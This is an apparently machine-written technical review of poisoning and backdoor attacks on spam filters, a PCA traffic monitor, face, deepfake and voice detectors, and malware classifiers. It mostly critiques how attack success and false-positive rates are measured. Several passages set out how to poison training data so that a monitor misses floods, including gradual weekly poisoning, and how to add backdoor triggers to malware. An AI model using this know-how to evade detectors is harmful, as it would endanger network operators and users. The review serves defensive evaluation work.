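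Nelson and colleagues tested poisoning budgets from 0.1% to 10% of a training set of 10,000 messages. At 1%, or 101 messages, an attack using 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. They plotted the losses at other budgets without stating the figures. A standard English dictionary did less damage than the Usenet list because it lacks slang and common misspellings. An idealised attack using every possible word soon made the filter mark all legitimate mail as spam.

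They did not say whether the 36% includes mail marked "unsure". SpamBayes in effect has two false-positive rates, one for each cut-off. A user who leaves unsure mail in the inbox loses only legitimate messages that score above 0.9, while one who moves it to a separate folder also loses those that score between 0.15 and 0.9.

The size of the poisoning budget also depends on whether it is measured in messages or words. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack added 6.4 times as many words as the original training set contained, so the attacker had written about 86% of the text the filter learned from.

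The paper's targeted attack, called the focused attack, tries to block one particular legitimate message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the words the message will contain and puts them in spam. With 300 attack messages added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the label of 60% of the target messages. (The paper gives the share of attack messages as 16%, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

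These percentages are attack success rates. The focused attack would count as an integrity attack in the later usage, but Nelson and colleagues reported results only for the targets. Without the false-positive rate on the user's other mail, readers cannot tell how selective the attack was.

### Resetting the cut-offs

The dictionary attack tends to raise the scores of spam as well as those of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues therefore suspected that spam might still score higher than legitimate mail, in which case new cut-offs would repair the filter. They trained the filter on half of the poisoned training set, scored the other half, and chose the cut-offs using

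g(t) = (spam below t) / (spam below t + legitimate mail above t).

In one version, the upper cut-off was the score at which g was 0.95, so that 19 spam messages fell below it for every legitimate message above it. This rule fixes the ratio between two kinds of error but lets the FPR vary. Suppose the second half holds 2,500 messages of each kind. A cut-off with 2 legitimate messages above it and 38 spam messages below it satisfies the rule, with an FPR of 0.08% and a TPR of 98.5%. So does a cut-off with 100 legitimate messages above and 1,900 spam messages below, with an FPR of 4% and a TPR of 24%.

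With the new cut-offs, the filter marked no legitimate mail as spam at any budget, and it marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But even at a budget of 1%, it also marked almost all the spam as unsure. At the upper cut-off, the FPR was zero and the TPR was close to zero, so users would have had to sort nearly all their spam by hand.

Nelson and colleagues concluded that the defence did not adequately separate the two kinds of mail, and planned to try other cut-offs. Their result applies only to the cut-offs that this rule picked from contaminated data. Comparing the TPR at a fixed FPR before and after poisoning would have shown how much of the filter's ability to rank spam above legitimate mail remained.

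Their other defence tests each message's effect on a small trial filter and discards messages that do too much harm. It caught every dictionary-attack message without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect the focused attack, which harms only a message that has not yet arrived.

Screening also has side effects. Huang and colleagues report that, for a filter trained on 1,000 messages, screening lowered the share of legitimate mail classified correctly from 98% to 95% and raised the share of spam classified correctly from 80% to 87%. Lowering the filter's cut-off for spam could produce the same kind of change without improving how it ranks messages.

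### How a network monitor derives its threshold

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004), in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, designed a monitor for large backbone networks. It looks for sudden changes in traffic, such as a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with data. The monitor needs no labelled examples:

1. It records the traffic on every link at regular intervals for a week.
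2. A statistical method called principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns across links that account for most of the variation. The monitor treats the first four, which mainly reflect the daily rise and fall in use, as normal.
3. For each measurement, it subtracts whatever the normal patterns explain and adds up the squares of what is left on each link. The sum is the score.
4. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

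There is no calibration set. The monitor derives the threshold from the variance of the training traffic along each of the remaining patterns, λ₅, λ₆ and so on. If φ₁ is the sum of these variances, φ₂ the sum of their squares and φ₃ the sum of their cubes, the threshold is

φ₁ [ c√(2φ₂h²)/φ₁ + 1 + φ₂h(h − 1)/φ₁² ]^(1/h), with h = 1 − 2φ₁φ₃/(3φ₂²).

The target FPR affects the threshold only through c, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the target. For a target of 0.1%, c is 3.09. The other terms are computed from the training traffic. If all the leftover variances double, the threshold doubles too.

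The formula gives the intended FPR only if traffic follows a multivariate normal distribution and new traffic resembles the training traffic. Lakhina and colleagues thought their data was reasonably close to normal but had not checked this carefully. They tested the monitor on three week-long datasets, using two other methods to decide which anomalies were real. At a nominal FPR of 0.1%, each test should have produced about one false alarm in roughly 1,000 measurements, but the actual counts ranged from 0 to 13, or up to 1.3%.

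They attributed most of the false alarms to the reference methods, which had underestimated some real anomalies. But Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, found this kind of monitor hard to tune in practice. The nominal false-positive rate was only approximate even without an attacker.

### How added traffic changes the model and the threshold

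*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) considers an attacker who plans to flood one route through the network. In the week before the flood, while the monitor is collecting training data, the attacker adds fluctuating traffic to that route.

The added traffic can raise the threshold. In an invented example with only one leftover pattern, the formula puts the threshold for a 0.1% FPR at about 3.3 standard deviations from the mean. If the attacker's traffic doubles the standard deviation during training, the threshold moves to about 6.7 of the original standard deviations. The attacker then stops adding traffic and launches the flood. A flood that shifts traffic by 5 of the original standard deviations now sets off the alarm about 5% of the time, down from about 95% before the poisoning. Ordinary traffic sets it off less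 than once in a billion measurements, although the nominal FPR is still 0.1%.

The model can change as well. PCA picks out whatever varies most, so if traffic on the route fluctuates enough during training, the monitor may treat those fluctuations as normal and subtract most of a later flood before calculating the score. Lowering the threshold would undo the damage in the invented example, but it would help little here because the flood would score only slightly higher than ordinary traffic.

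The monitor keeps only four normal patterns, so the new one also pushes out an old one, whose everyday variation now adds to the scores. The formula allows for that variation but assumes it is normally distributed, which a daily cycle is not. The real FPR could therefore be above or below 0.1%, and the only way to find out is to count alarms on clean traffic that the monitor has not trained on.

Even an operator who does this may overlook the attack. The defence in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* turns off learning when false alarms become too frequent, so it would not react if they became rarer.

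Rubinstein and colleagues tested the attack on traffic from Abilene, a US research network. Without poisoning, the monitor missed about 4% of simulated floods. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the affected links doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. Huang and colleagues report a similar increase, from 3.67% to 28% with 10% more traffic, for an attacker who could see only the traffic at the point of entry. These traffic increases are not comparable with the poisoning budget for the spam filter, because the network attacker slightly alters many measurements instead of inserting a few new ones.

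Gradual poisoning exploits weekly retraining. Each week the monitor discards the measurements it flagged and trains on the rest. The attacker begins with too little extra traffic to set off many alarms and adds more every week, so each new model tolerates more than the last. Half of the floods escaped detection after three weeks of 5% increases. Huang and colleagues found that weekly increases of 1% or 2% took many weeks to do as much harm but were harder to notice.

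These miss rates combine the effects of a changed threshold and a changed model. A short paper from the same group, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009), separates the two effects by drawing ROC curves for the poisoned monitor. A lower curve means that the model itself has become worse at distinguishing floods from ordinary traffic. The paper reports that even small attacks can undermine detection.

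In 2009 the group published a defence called Antidote, which replaced both parts of the monitor. Its version of PCA measures spread by distances from the median, which a few extreme measurements can hardly change. Its new threshold is based on the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. Huang and colleagues report that Antidote substantially reduces the effect of outliers and can reject poisoned training data.

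### Flipped labels and a possible shift in the threshold

In October 2026, Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026), in *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, tested a simpler form of poisoning. They trained a classifier to distinguish flood attacks from benign network connections after changing some of the attack labels in the training data to "benign". The classifier was a simulated quantum circuit with only 24 adjustable parameters, so the results may not apply to larger detectors. The test set held 284 attacks and 216 benign connections:

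| Attack labels flipped | Attacks missed (ASR) | Benign connections flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 of 284 (0%) | 24 of 216 (11.1%) |
| 10% | 0 of 284 (0%) | 11 of 216 (5.1%) |
| 15% | 110 of 284 (38.7%) | 6 of 216 (2.8%) |

Ajmal and colleagues concluded that the model had shifted towards classifying connections as benign, which reduces false alarms but lets attacks through. Raising the threshold of an undamaged detector would have the same effect, and all three rows could lie on a single ROC curve. A detector that catches every attack at an FPR of 5.1% also catches every attack at 11.1%, and it might well catch only 61.3% at 2.8%. The unpoisoned model could lie on the same curve, since it made 39 errors on the 500 test connections, and if all of them were false alarms, its FPR was 18%. If the models do share one curve, the flipped labels did no lasting damage, and an operator could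 repair the detector by lowering the threshold.

In theory, random label flips should have exactly this effect on an ideal learner. If 15% of attack labels are flipped to "benign", a connection that is an attack with probability p is labeled as one with probability 0.85p. The ranking of connections stays the same, but the learner classifies a connection as an attack only when p is above 0.5/0.85, or about 0.59, instead of 0.50. With 10% flipped, the cut-off is about 0.56. This could explain the results only if more than a third of the attacks had probabilities between 0.56 and 0.59. That seems unlikely, so training probably produced a different model at 15%, not just a higher threshold.

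The repeated training runs also suggest this. Ajmal and colleagues trained each version five times from different random starting points. At 15% poisoning, all five runs ended within 0.8 percentage points of about 76% accuracy. Without poisoning, some runs ended near 92% and others near 75%. Their average of 85.5% fits three runs in the better group and two in the worse one. Poisoning may have pushed every run into a poor solution that clean training sometimes reaches. If each run had a two-in-five chance of ending there without poisoning, all five would do so only about 1% of the time, so the flipped labels probably had some effect.

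For each poisoning rate, the table shows only the run with the highest accuracy on validation data, which also contained flipped labels. At 5%, that run classified 95.2% of the test connections correctly, while the average across all five runs was 86.8%. The other four runs may therefore have missed attacks even when the best run had an ASR of zero.

A researcher could compare the TPRs of the clean and poisoned models at the same FPR, such as 5%. This would require a new threshold for each model but no retraining, because the circuit produces a value between −1 and +1, which the classifier thresholds at zero. If both models caught about the same share of attacks, the flipped labels would have moved only the operating point. If the poisoned model caught clearly fewer, the flipped labels would have made it worse at distinguishing attacks from benign traffic.

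The comparison should include every run, since clean runs already differ so much. Stricter false-positive limits also require more benign data, because 216 connections would allow only 2 false alarms at a target of 1% and none at 0.1%.

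## Backdoored face and deepfake detectors: counting attack success

Ordinary test items do not contain a backdoor's trigger, so researchers add it to test items and measure the attack success rate (ASR) on those. The ASR can change by tens of percentage points depending on which items the researchers count and how many of them a clean model would also get wrong.

### How the measure began

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published BadNets, the model for many later backdoor attacks, in 2017. They poisoned a handwritten-digit recogniser, using a few bright pixels as the trigger, and a traffic-sign recogniser, using an image about the size of a sticky note. They reported an error rate on images with the trigger rather than an ASR. They measured this error against the attacker's labels, so a low error meant a successful attack. When the attack aimed at a single digit, that error was at most 0.09%,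 and the error on clean images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. The sign recogniser labelled more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. In another version of the attack, any wrong label counted as a success. For a detector with only two outputs, counting any wrong label gives the same result as counting only the attacker's chosen label.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, did use the term "attack success rate". They attacked a face recogniser that could identify 1,283 people, with a dataset of about 600,000 images. The attacker wanted it to identify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as one chosen person, for example an employee with access to a building. Chen and colleagues reported three measures:

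- the ASR, or the share of images with the trigger that the model labels as the target person
- accuracy on clean test images, which should stay close to a clean model's
- the success rate with a wrong trigger, such as a different pair of glasses, which should be zero

With 57 poisoned images of people in purple sunglasses, the ASR was around 90%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for the clean model. Other glasses never triggered the backdoor. Testing other glasses matters because a model that confused anyone in glasses with the target would also have a high ASR, but its owner could easily discover the fault by accident, and strangers could exploit it.

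The pairing of ASR with clean accuracy has lasted. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) still uses both for backdoors in language models.

### A cut-off on confidence

Chen and colleagues accepted a label only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, and otherwise counted the answer as "not sure". They dropped this requirement for the wrong-trigger test, which made that test stricter because even a low-probability match with the target would have counted as a failure.

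A cut-off of 0.85 does not fix the false-positive rate. If the recogniser is treated as an impostor detector, this rate is the share of genuine users it rejects, which depends on how confident the model is about genuine users. Chen and colleagues took 0.85 from earlier work on fooling face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. On one network in that work, the cut-off rejected every ordinary impostor but also 7.7% of genuine photos. A second network needed a cut-off of 0.90, which rejected 8% of genuine photos and still let in 0.4% of impostors. Rejecting every impostor would have meant rejecting 59% of genuine photos.

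Chen and colleagues' clean model classified 97.83% of test photos correctly. If that figure includes the 0.85 cut-off, as their description implies, the model rejected at most 2.2% of genuine photos. The same cut-off would then have given an FPR of 7.7% on one network and no more than 2.2% on another. Poisoning can also change a model's confidence, so comparing a clean and a poisoned network at the same FPR would require recalibrating the cut-off for each on genuine photos.

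The cut-off can also greatly change the ASR. In the eyeglass-frame experiments, one person's success rate at impersonating an actress fell from 88% to 48% when the match score had to exceed 0.85. The cut-off hardly mattered in Chen and colleagues' simplest attack, which used a single face photo as the trigger, because the poisoned model's confidence in the target was almost 1.

### What goes into the fraction

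In symbols, the attack success rate is

ASR = |{x ∈ S : f(x′) = t}| / |S|,

where f is the poisoned model, t is the attacker's target label, x′ is item x with the trigger added, and S is the set of items that the researcher counts.

Suppose a test has 500 real face images and 500 fakes, and the attacker wants fakes to pass as real. Without the trigger, the poisoned detector already misses 100 of the fakes. With it, the detector misses 300, including the same 100, and labels all the real images as real. The ASR could be any of these:

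| Items counted (invented figures) | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 800 of 1,000 | 80% |
| Fakes only | 300 of 500 | 60% |
| Fakes that the poisoned detector catches without the trigger | 200 of 400 | 50% |

Counting all the images gives the attacker credit for real images that needed no attack. In Chen and colleagues' test this would have added less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the target was one of 1,283 people, but in a detector with two classes it can add a great deal. *BITE* (2022), a study of backdoors in text classifiers, leaves out items that already belong to the target class. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts only items that the poisoned model classifies correctly before the trigger is added. This removes errors unrelated to the trigger, but the set of items then depends on the poisoned model, so the ASRs of two attacks may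 be based on different items. Some malware studies avoid this difference by counting only files that the clean model detects.

The ASR also depends on how visible the trigger is during the test. Chen and colleagues poisoned one model with 115 images that had a faint random pattern blended into them. The ASR was 1.8% when they tested the model with the pattern at 10% strength, 54% at 20%, and 97% at 50%.

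Some tests have very few items. For a trial with real glasses, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, so each person had only five photos with each pair, and one photo changed that person's ASR by 20 points. With reading glasses and 80 poisoned images, they reported an ASR of at least 20% for everyone, or at least one photo in five. One success may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but five photos are too few to estimate the success rate well. Even if the photos were independent, one success in five would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 72%.

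Averaging ASR over training runs can also hide how much an attack's success varies between runs. If an attack fools a detector on two thirds of the items in each of three runs, its average ASR is 67%. The average is the same if the attack works on every item in two runs and on none in the third. An attacker who needs only a few items to get through would prefer the first attack, because the second fails completely in one of the three runs. Researchers should therefore report the ASR for each run as well as the average.

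### Subtracting the clean model's errors

Jamdar and Belman (2025), in *SyntheticPop*, tested a voice-authentication system that tries to tell live speakers from fake recordings by the small pops of breath that reach a microphone. In one attack, they flipped 20% of the training labels. The attack success rate, which they defined as the share of fakes accepted as real, was 60.96%. But a clean model trained on the same amount of data accepted 60.56% of fakes, so they discounted the result.

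Their main attack, also called SyntheticPop, added artificial pops to 20% of the fake recordings used for training:

| Model | Fakes accepted (ASR) | Real recordings flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, full training set | 31.31% | 25.53% |
| Clean, smaller balanced set | 60.56% | 79.14% |
| 20% of labels flipped, smaller set | 60.96% | 78.68% |
| SyntheticPop, smaller set | 95.88% | 0% |

The baseline has to match the poisoned model in everything except the poison. Jamdar and Belman's abstract compares the clean model's accuracy of 69% with 37% after label flipping, but that clean model was trained on the full set and the poisoned model on a smaller one. The clean model trained on the smaller set was 37.5% accurate, so nearly all of the apparent damage came from using less data.

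SyntheticPop raised the ASR by 35 points over the proper baseline, but this isn't clear evidence that it made the detector worse either. The clean model was worse than guessing, since it flagged 79% of real recordings and only 39% of fakes. The poisoned model flagged no real recordings and 4% of fakes. At an FPR of zero, the clean model might have caught anywhere from none to 39% of the fakes, so the attack may only have moved the operating point.

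Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed subtracting the clean model's success rate on the same triggered items:

excess success = ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the clean model.

They call this the attack success rate difference, and tried it on text classifiers. Some triggers were inserted words, while others changed the structure or style of a whole sentence. These are some of the results for BERT, a widely used language model:

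| Trigger | Task | Clean model | Poisoned model | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | Film reviews | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 points |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 points |
| Biblical style | Film reviews | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.72 points |
| Poetic style | Hate speech | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 points |

All four attacks had an ASR of at least 90%, but poisoning made almost no difference to the last one. Shen and colleagues found two reasons why clean models failed so often on the rewritten text. Some of it was unlike anything in the training data, and some had changed in meaning, so the attacker's label was now correct even though it was counted as an error.

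Their formula uses the absolute value of the difference, so an attack that backfired would also get a positive score. A signed difference avoids this, but it is still limited by the clean model's failure rate. A clean model that fails on 88.55% of items leaves at most 11.45 points for an attack to add, and the poetic trigger added about 13% of that. Readers therefore need the clean model's rate as well as the difference.

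The same problem occurs with images when attackers design triggers that can confuse a model on their own. In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022), the triggers fooled a clean model up to 45.65% of the time and a poisoned one up to 98.98%. Nearly half of the successes on the poisoned model may therefore have needed no poisoning.

### Face-spoofing detectors and the average error

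A face-spoofing detector tries to determine whether a camera is looking at a live person or at a printed photo or screen. Researchers in this field usually follow the standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, which has its own names for the two kinds of error. APCER is the share of spoofs accepted as live, or one minus the TPR. BPCER is the share of live faces rejected as spoofs, or the FPR. Their mean is the average classification error rate:

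ACER = (APCER + BPCER) / 2.

If there are several types of spoof, APCER is often the error rate on the type the detector misses most, as in *Deep Pixel-wise Binary Supervision for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2019). For example, a detector that misses 1% of printed photos and 9% of screens has an APCER of 9%. If its FPR is 3%, its ACER is the average of the two, 6%.

Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, paired the ACER with the ASR. Their attacker picks one spoof image as the trigger and hides its facial features in live images used for training, so that the detector will later accept that spoof. They tested two detectors, STDN and PatchNet, on two public video collections, SiW and OULU-NPU. They also compared their way of hiding the features with two others, including one called TIP-IM. Their summary of the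 results includes these cases:

| Detector and test data | Way of hiding the features | Injection rate | ACER before | ACER after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, SiW, trained on prints and tested on screens | Their own | 50% | 12.68% | 19.06% | 100% |
| STDN, same test | TIP-IM | 50% | 13.66% | 11.56% | 92.31% |
| PatchNet, SiW | Their own | 60% | 2.56% | 1.98% | 100% |
| PatchNet, OULU-NPU | Their own | 80% | 8.37% | 8.00% | 43.33% |

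Iwamatsu and colleagues write that the ACER hardly changed when the attack on STDN reached an ASR of almost 100%, but for their own method it rose by half. The attack on PatchNet is better evidence of a hidden backdoor, although an attacker would need great control over the training data to achieve its injection rate of 60%.

Iwamatsu and colleagues do not give the threshold. *Face Presentation Attack Detection in Learned Color-liked Space* (2018) describes a common choice, the score at which the two error rates are equal on a development set. At that threshold, the FPR depends on how good the detector is. If they used it, the FPR of the first model in the table was probably near 13% before the attack and 19% after it, far above 1%.

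Even a low ACER is a poor measure of performance at a strict threshold. PatchNet's ACER of 1.98% after poisoning could come from an FPR of 0.1% and a miss rate of 3.9%, which would make it a good detector. It could equally come from an FPR of 3.9% and a miss rate of 0.1%, in which case the TPR at 0.1% FPR might have collapsed without affecting the ACER.

The ASR is less sensitive to this problem because the attack succeeds when the detector misses a spoof, and a stricter FPR could only increase misses. But a stricter FPR could also raise the success rate on the clean model, a baseline that Iwamatsu and colleagues show only in a plot. This baseline is especially important for the STDN test because the trigger was a screen image from another collection, while the training spoofs were all prints, so a clean detector might well have missed it too.

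Other studies of attacks on face recognition fix one of the error rates. *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020) sets the threshold for an FPR of 1% on validation data and reports both errors on the test set. *FD-MAD* (2026) tests detectors of morphed photos, which blend two people's faces into one, and reports the FPR at miss rates of 1% and 20%. Iwamatsu and colleagues could have used either approach to compare the clean and poisoned detectors at a common operating point.

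### Deepfake detectors and wrong passcodes

Yuan, Dong and Li (2025), in *Where the Devil Hides*, put backdoors in eight deepfake detectors. The trigger was a nearly invisible pattern that varied with the image and a secret passcode. For the main experiments, they took 10,000 real and 10,000 fake faces from a public dataset and poisoned 10% of the real ones. In one version, they labelled the poisoned images as fake, and the attack succeeded when the detector flagged a real face as fake. In the other, they kept the correct label, and the attack succeeded when a fake face passed as real.

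| Range across eight detectors | Real faces flagged as fake | Fakes passed as real |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model's accuracy | 96.3–98.6% | 96.3–98.6% |
| Poisoned model's accuracy without the trigger | 95.1–99.0% | 96.3–98.9% |
| ASR with the right passcode | 98.8–100% | 90.1–97.7% |
| ASR with a wrong passcode | 0–2.2% | 0–8.5% |

The low rates with wrong passcodes are good evidence that the detectors had learned to respond to a particular pattern, not to any slight distortion. To teach them this, Yuan and colleagues added patterns from other passcodes to half the images of one class and left the labels correct. They give the poisoning rate as 5% of the training set, but an attacker would have to alter closer to 30% once those extra images are counted.

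Tests with wrong passcodes don't show how a clean model would respond, because the poisoned detectors had learned from extra training images to ignore wrong passcodes. When the aim was to pass fakes as real, Yuan and colleagues also designed the trigger to fool an existing deepfake detector. This step raised the ASR on four detectors from 84–87% to 96–98%. Some of the attack's success may therefore come from a trigger that would also fool a clean detector. They plotted the ASR for an unpoisoned model but did not give the number.

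They also did not state a threshold, FPR or TPR. Because the data had equal numbers of real and fake faces, accuracy was one minus the average of the FPR and the miss rate, and that average is much like an ACER. An accuracy of 95% could therefore mean an FPR anywhere from 0% to 10%. If a common FPR of 0.1% required higher thresholds, the ASR could rise for fakes passed as real and fall for real faces flagged as fake.

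When Yuan and colleagues tested the detectors on a dataset not used in training, accuracy was sometimes barely above 50%, while the ASR was close to 100%. A detector that called every image fake would get similar figures in the first version of the attack, with 50% accuracy on balanced data and an ASR of 100%, with or without a trigger. The matching accuracies of the clean and poisoned models do not rule this out, since both may be nearly useless on the new data.

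### Why accuracy barely moves when the attacked class is rare

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each class, weighted by how common the class is. Suppose a class makes up a share β of the test items, and poisoning lowers the accuracy on that class from a to b without affecting the others. Overall accuracy then falls by

β(a − b),

which can never be more than β.

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) applied this bound to a system that identifies vehicles by sound. Only 2.7% of its roughly 9,600 clips were trucks. Relabelling 48 truck clips (0.5% of all clips) as cars made the model label 95.7% of test trucks as cars. Overall accuracy was 87.6% before and after the attack. Dahme describes the bound as independent of the model and the attack, but it covers only the accuracy lost on the attacked class. Poison that also caused errors on cars or buses could lower accuracy by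 more.

The ASR of 95.7% is an average over three training runs, with a 95% interval of 88% to 100%. The interval reflects variation between runs but not the uncertainty from testing on so few trucks. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 39 trucks, in which case each truck would change a run's ASR by 2.6 percentage points. A run that misclassified 37 of 39 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

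The unchanged accuracy is also a little suspicious. According to Dahme, the clean model labelled almost no trucks as cars. If it recognised most of them as trucks, the poisoned models' errors on trucks should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Either the poisoned models improved on other vehicles by the same amount, or the clean model was already labelling many trucks as something else, such as buses. In the second case, the attack replaced some existing mistakes with new ones and did less harm than the ASR suggests. The clean model's accuracy on trucks would show which explanation is right.

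Dahme also tried a version with a trigger, a small patch added to the sound's visual representation. The model labelled 94.87% of trucks as cars whether or not the patch was present. The trigger had no effect because the relabelling had already ruined the model's ability to recognise trucks. If ASR had been measured only on items with the trigger, the backdoor would have seemed successful.

Checking the accuracy for each class would expose this sort of failure, but not a backdoor that works only when the trigger is present. The TPR at a fixed FPR can reveal some attacks that overall accuracy hides. Suppose 1% of all files are malicious and one malware family makes up 3% of those. If poisoning makes a detector miss the whole family and changes nothing else, accuracy falls by at most 0.03 percentage points, but the TPR can fall by 3 points. A large test set could reveal the drop in TPR, while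 the drop in accuracy would probably be mistaken for noise.

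## Backdoored malware classifiers and their false-positive limits

Malware researchers often report the true-positive rate (TPR) at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, 1% or both. Two influential studies of backdoors in malware classifiers used neither limit, so their attack success rates (ASRs) were measured at other FPRs, one of which is unknown.

### Where the 0.1% and 1% limits come from

In *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021), Nguyen, Raff and colleagues put the ratio of benign to malicious files on a network at about 80 to 1. They write that companies want a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% in production, and preferably 0.001% or less. There is no agreed limit, and published work ranges from 0.1% down to 0.00002%. But *Transferable Cost-Aware Security Policy Implementation for Malware Detection Using Deep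 Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used 5%, arguing that organisations choose a rate at which their experts can examine every alert.

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), which introduced a widely used malware benchmark, reports detection rates at FPR limits of 0.1% and 1%. The benchmark contains features of 1.1 million Windows programs, such as their size and the functions they import. Anderson and Roth also trained a baseline detector with LightGBM, software that combines many small decision trees. With a threshold of 0.871, it caught about 93% of malware at an FPR just under 0.1%. At an FPR just under 1%, it caught a little over 98%. If benign files outnumber malicious ones by 80 to 1, about 92% of the detector's alarms would be correct at the stricter limit and only 55% at the looser one.

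Anderson and Roth call their dataset relatively easy. They labelled a program malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products flagged it, and benign only if none did. They also chose their thresholds on the test data, as did all the earlier malware studies that Nguyen and colleagues checked. Nguyen and colleagues instead set thresholds on validation data and applied them to SOREL-20M, a collection of 20 million Windows files from the security company Sophos:

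| Detector and data | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Data used to set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, EMBER | 98.2% | 93.0% | Test |
| LightGBM, SOREL-20M | 80.6% (actual FPR 1.18%) | 52.6% (actual FPR 0.15%) | Validation |
| Neural network, SOREL-20M | 97.8% (actual FPR 0.87%) | 94.4% (actual FPR 0.10%) | Validation |

In the SOREL-20M rows, tightening the false-positive limit from 1% to 0.1% lowered the neural network's TPR by 3 percentage points and LightGBM's by 28, so testing at one limit is not enough. LightGBM's false-positive rate also exceeded its target by half, although Nguyen and colleagues had aimed for 0.09% to leave a margin. The test set has 2.8 million benign files, so chance cannot explain the excess. The benign files in the validation and test sets probably differed.

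In *EMBER2024*, the successor to EMBER, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) still use the looser limit for their headline figure, a TPR of 94.48% at 1% FPR. They show the TPR at 0.1% FPR only on a plotted curve, though they note that many malware detection tasks need an FPR below 0.1%. Their 303,000 benign test files would be enough to measure it, since 303 false alarms give a relative error of about 11%. They also collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had detected at first. On these the AUC was still 0.954, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects what share of alarms are real, fell from 0.997 to 0.572.

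*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) quotes the 2018 figure of 93% at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but its experiments use a later EMBER classifier trained on different data. The quoted figure therefore does not give the operating point of the detector under attack.

Meeting an overall false-positive limit may not be enough for a particular customer. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes 58 business-critical Office documents that successive versions of a malware detector kept flagging. Raising the threshold enough to clear them would have let nearly every file through.

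### A backdoor that any malware can use

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studied an attacker who submits harmless programs to services where security companies collect training data. The programs contain a trigger, here a fixed combination of feature values, and are correctly labeled "benign". The attacker later adds the same trigger to malware.

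They attacked two classifiers trained on EMBER's 600,000 labelled programs: LightGBM with Anderson and Roth's settings, and a neural network called EmberNN. They reported the poisoned classifier's accuracy on trigger-bearing malware, so the ASR is 100% minus that figure. These are averages over five runs for one way of choosing the trigger, which used 8 features for LightGBM and 32 for EmberNN:

| Classifier | Poisoned programs | Share of training set | Accuracy on trigger-bearing malware | FPR on clean files |
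|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | None | 0% | 100% by definition | 1.12% |
| LightGBM | 1,500 | 0.25% | 30.9% | 1.14% |
| LightGBM | 6,000 | 1% | 2.8% | 1.16% |
| LightGBM | 12,000 | 2% | 0.04% | 1.21% |
| EmberNN | None | 0% | 100% by definition | 0.67% |
| EmberNN | 3,000 | 0.5% | 13.2% | 0.78% |
| EmberNN | 6,000 | 1% | 20.4% | 0.70% |
| EmberNN | 12,000 | 2% | 28.3% | 0.74% |

Adding more poison strengthened the attack on LightGBM but weakened this attack on EmberNN. Severi and colleagues found that trigger size mattered more for EmberNN than the number of poisoned programs. Later attacks needed far less poison. *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* reports accuracy near 0% on malware carrying the trigger when poisoned programs made up 0.01% of their class. Severi and colleagues instead measured poison as a share of the whole training set, half of which was benign, so their 1% equals 2%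 of the benign class.

The false-positive rate hardly changed. The largest rise for LightGBM, 0.09 percentage points, means about 90 more false alarms on the 100,000 benign test files. But a limit of 0.1% allows only 100 false alarms, so a change that looks negligible at a rate of 1.12% could matter a lot at the stricter limit. The rise may differ between thresholds, though, and might be much smaller among the highest scores. EmberNN's rate shows no trend as the budget grows, so some of its increase may come from retraining.

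Severi and colleagues do not state a threshold or describe resetting one after poisoning. Their clean LightGBM model had an FPR of 1.12% and a TPR of 98.3%, close to Anderson and Roth's result at an FPR of 1%. The ASRs for this model are therefore a fair guide to those at a 1% FPR. For an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold would have to be much higher, and the clean model would miss about 7% of malware instead of 1.7%. The study also covered a PDF classifier and an Android classifier, whose clean FPRs were about 0.25%, so its ASRs come from several operating points.

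Most of these results come from changing feature values directly, which may not be possible in a working program. When Severi and colleagues restricted the trigger to 17 features that their software could change in real files, the same attack with 6,000 poisoned programs reduced LightGBM's accuracy on malware carrying the trigger to 56%, an ASR of 44%. In a separate check on 100 malware files, only 47 could carry the LightGBM trigger and still behave maliciously in a test environment. The ASR does not account for files that an attacker could not use because they fail such a check.

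### When the trigger itself looks suspicious

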